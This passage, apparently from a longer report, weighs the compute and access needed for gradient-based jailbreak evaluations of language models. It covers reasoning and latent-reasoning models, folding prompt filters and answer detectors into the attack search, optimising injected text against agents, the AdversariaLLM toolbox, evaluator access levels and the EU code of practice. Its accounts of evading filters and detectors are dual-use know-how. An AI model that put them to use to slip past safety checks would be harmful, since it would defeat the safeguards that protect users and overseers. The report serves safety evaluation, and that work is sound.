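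Reasoning also makes the search take more compute. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning between the suffix and the target answer, each forward pass covers about 100 times as many tokens as it would without reasoning, so the 50 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model become about 5,000. An attacker can avoid this by targeting only the first words of the reasoning, but a model whose reasoning begins by complying may still refuse later.

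Some newer models reason in hidden vectors instead of words, which makes them harder for people to monitor but easier to attack with gradients. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) runs such models through all their reasoning steps, measures the loss on the answer, and passes the gradient back through every step to a prefix in the prompt. The gradient can pass through these steps because hidden vectors vary smoothly, whereas written reasoning requires the model to pick a token at each step. The search used only 30 steps of 40 candidates, and several of the models were built from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, so the results are little guide to how much compute the attack would need at frontier scale.

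### Separate filters and detectors

Companies usually deploy a model with other safeguards. Schwinn and colleagues list filters that check the prompt, detectors that check the answer, and systems that monitor users' behaviour, such as how many requests they send.

An evaluator who has the weights of a prompt filter can include it in the search by minimising

L(x) + λ · D(x)

where L is the token-forcing loss, D is the filter's harmfulness score and λ sets how much the filter counts. But the filter and the model may split text into different tokens. A gradient for one model's tokens then has no direct counterpart for the other's, though the evaluator can still score whole candidate texts on both.

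A detector that checks the model's answer is harder to include. The REINFORCE method of Geisler and colleagues could use the detector's score as it uses a judge's, but sampling answers takes a lot of compute. Generating a 300-token answer for each of the 256,000 candidates in a standard GCG run would take about three times as much compute as the run itself, not counting the detector. A search that evaluates one prompt at a time cannot account for monitoring of user behaviour.

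Testing a detector on its own is simpler, but the result can be hard to interpret. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) describes an embedding-space attack on a jailbreak detector that flags any prompt that scores above 0. The attack took 100 gradient steps on each of 20 prompts and could move each prompt's embeddings by at most 0.5 in total distance. The average score fell from 3.681 to 3.675, and the detector still flagged every prompt.

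The paper explains why the detector's score hardly moved by saying that the average score, about 3.7, far exceeds the limit of 0.5 on the distance between embeddings. But a score and a distance measure different things, so comparing them explains nothing. The score could have hardly moved because the detector is robust, the limit was too tight or the attack was weak. Raising the limit until the detector failed would have helped to separate these explanations. Even a successful attack on the detector would not show that the same prompt gets a harmful answer from the model behind it.

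Outsiders also can't see which part of a commercial system stopped an attack. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of the suffixes that Zou and colleagues transferred to commercial models in 2023. Some of those models later resisted the suffixes, but it is unclear whether the developers had made the models more robust or had just added a filter.

### Agents that act over many turns

An agent calls outside programs, reads what they return and decides what to do next. A web page or a database has no gradient, so the evaluator can't trace how a change in the attack text would affect an action ten turns later. The evaluator can instead record a session and optimise the attack text to change the agent's next action, with everything else before it held fixed. But once the attack changes an early action, the rest of the recording no longer applies.

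Running a complete session for every candidate would take a great deal of compute. A session of 50 turns with 1,000 tokens each is 500 times as long as the 100-token prompt in the original budget. If compute grows in proportion to length, testing 200 behaviours on a 7-billion-parameter model would take 25,000 GPU-hours. If each session also spent one minute waiting for tools, the 256,000 sessions for a single behaviour would add up to 178 days of waiting, though the evaluator could run many of them in parallel.

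The OpenAI researchers ran most of their attacks on most of their tasks, but made an exception for a browsing task because its inputs were much longer and structured differently. In that task, the model answered a question using a web page that contained planted instructions to output a particular word. When the model did enough reasoning, the planted instructions stopped working in most settings. Nobody had optimised them with gradients, so the result is weak evidence about what a white-box attacker could do. The gradient attack on Meta-SecAlign in the *Claudini* experiments did succeed, but it only had to make the model output one word in one response.

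### What AdversariaLLM fixes

Some obstacles are bugs and incompatible code. *AdversariaLLM* combines 12 attacks, six sets of prompts and a common model loader in one toolbox, and a companion package provides 13 judges. The attacks include GCG, PGD with and without rounding to real tokens, and black-box methods such as PAIR, so an evaluator can compare them using the same model set-up.

The toolbox's developers found several kinds of errors in existing code. Some chat templates differed from the official ones. Some programs used the wrong end-of-message tokens or cut long inputs at the wrong length. Some templates insert the current date, so the same experiment sends a different prompt when repeated on another day. Fixing the token-handling errors, including the whitespace error mentioned earlier, raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B by up to 28%.

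The paper also reports that a model may give different answers when it processes prompts of different lengths together. Over 256 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer as when it ran the prompt alone 19% of the time with the usual software and 71% of the time with the new code. Across six models, the paper reports that answers stayed identical for 2.12 times as many tokens on average with the new code, although its printed averages (22.1 and 55.6 tokens) give a factor of 2.5. One model accounts for much of the gain, and the new code did slightly worse on Phi-3-Mini.

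These improvements make results more reliable, but the paper reports no faster attacks or lower memory use. The toolbox does measure efficiency better. It records queries, running time and FLOPs at every step, and counts the search for a prompt separately from the sampling of answers, which matters when comparing a search such as GCG with a sampling method such as Best-of-N.

The toolbox works mainly with open-weight models and doesn't directly support defences that are separate from the model, such as *SmoothLLM*. Evaluators therefore still have to write much of the code to test a complete product.

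### What access outside evaluators get

Developers can run gradient attacks on their own commercial models, as OpenAI did on o1-preview and o1-mini. Outsiders depend on the access the developer gives them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, surveyed published evaluation reports and found that external evaluators often get only black-box access, little technical information, and days rather than weeks for testing. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

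A week is long enough to run the computation for a simple test. By the earlier arithmetic, one pass over 200 behaviours on a 400-billion-parameter model would take about 45 hours on 64 GPUs. Repeating it with five seeds against each of four defences would take 37 days. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt existing ones or rerun failed tests. For white-box attacks, the lack of time to adapt methods may matter more than the GPU-hours, because an attack not adapted to the defence can miss almost every failure.

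Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or when a decision to deploy depends on the result |

The grey-box level, AL2, includes output probabilities, hidden states and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, which would be enough for some of the tampering attacks that Che and colleagues tested. Only the highest level, AL3, includes gradients. An evaluator with AL2 instead of AL3 may lose little when searching for text attacks, since random search with output probabilities beat GCG in the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues. But an evaluator without gradients can't run the embedding-space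 attacks that exposed the weakness of circuit breakers.

Developers have a security reason to withhold gradients. The gradient for token v is the product e_v · g from the *HotFlip* formula, so a list of these values for the whole vocabulary is the embedding table multiplied by one vector g. If embeddings have d coordinates, d sufficiently different lists are enough to recover d and, up to a linear transformation, the table itself. A GCG run with 20 positions and 500 steps produces 10,000 lists, more than the 4,096 needed for a model with the embedding size of Llama-2-7B, so a single run could in principle leak the table.

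The developer could limit the leak by returning only the shortlist of tokens and the candidates' losses, which are all that GCG needs. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, such as letting evaluators work on the developer's premises or use some white-box tools through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They also mention secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that keep data hidden from the other party. These need to become more efficient and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale.

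### What the EU code asks for

The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is more specific about access than the reported practice. It asks developers to test their safeguards against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks with techniques that are at least state of the art. Developers must also give evaluation teams enough computing power and time, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. External evaluators should get the same, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

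Under the chapter, evaluation teams should have adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, but "as appropriate" lets the developer argue that a particular evaluation doesn't need gradients. Under the same chapter, developers should also consider the security risks of deeper access.

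The glossary's definition of "appropriate" doesn't settle the matter, because it covers best practices, the state of the art, and more innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues match these three categories to their three access levels, with white-box access in the last. On that reading, a developer could give outsiders only black-box access and still claim to follow best practice. The chapter also requires evaluators to match the abilities of likely attackers. This favours white-box tests for a model with public weights, but much less so for one that attackers can reach only through an API.

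According to the European Commission, the safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that signing the code is voluntary and that a provider may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. It also gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting access to a model. An evaluator who needs gradients may therefore get them through the Commission even if the developer refuses, but only if the Commission decides to request access.
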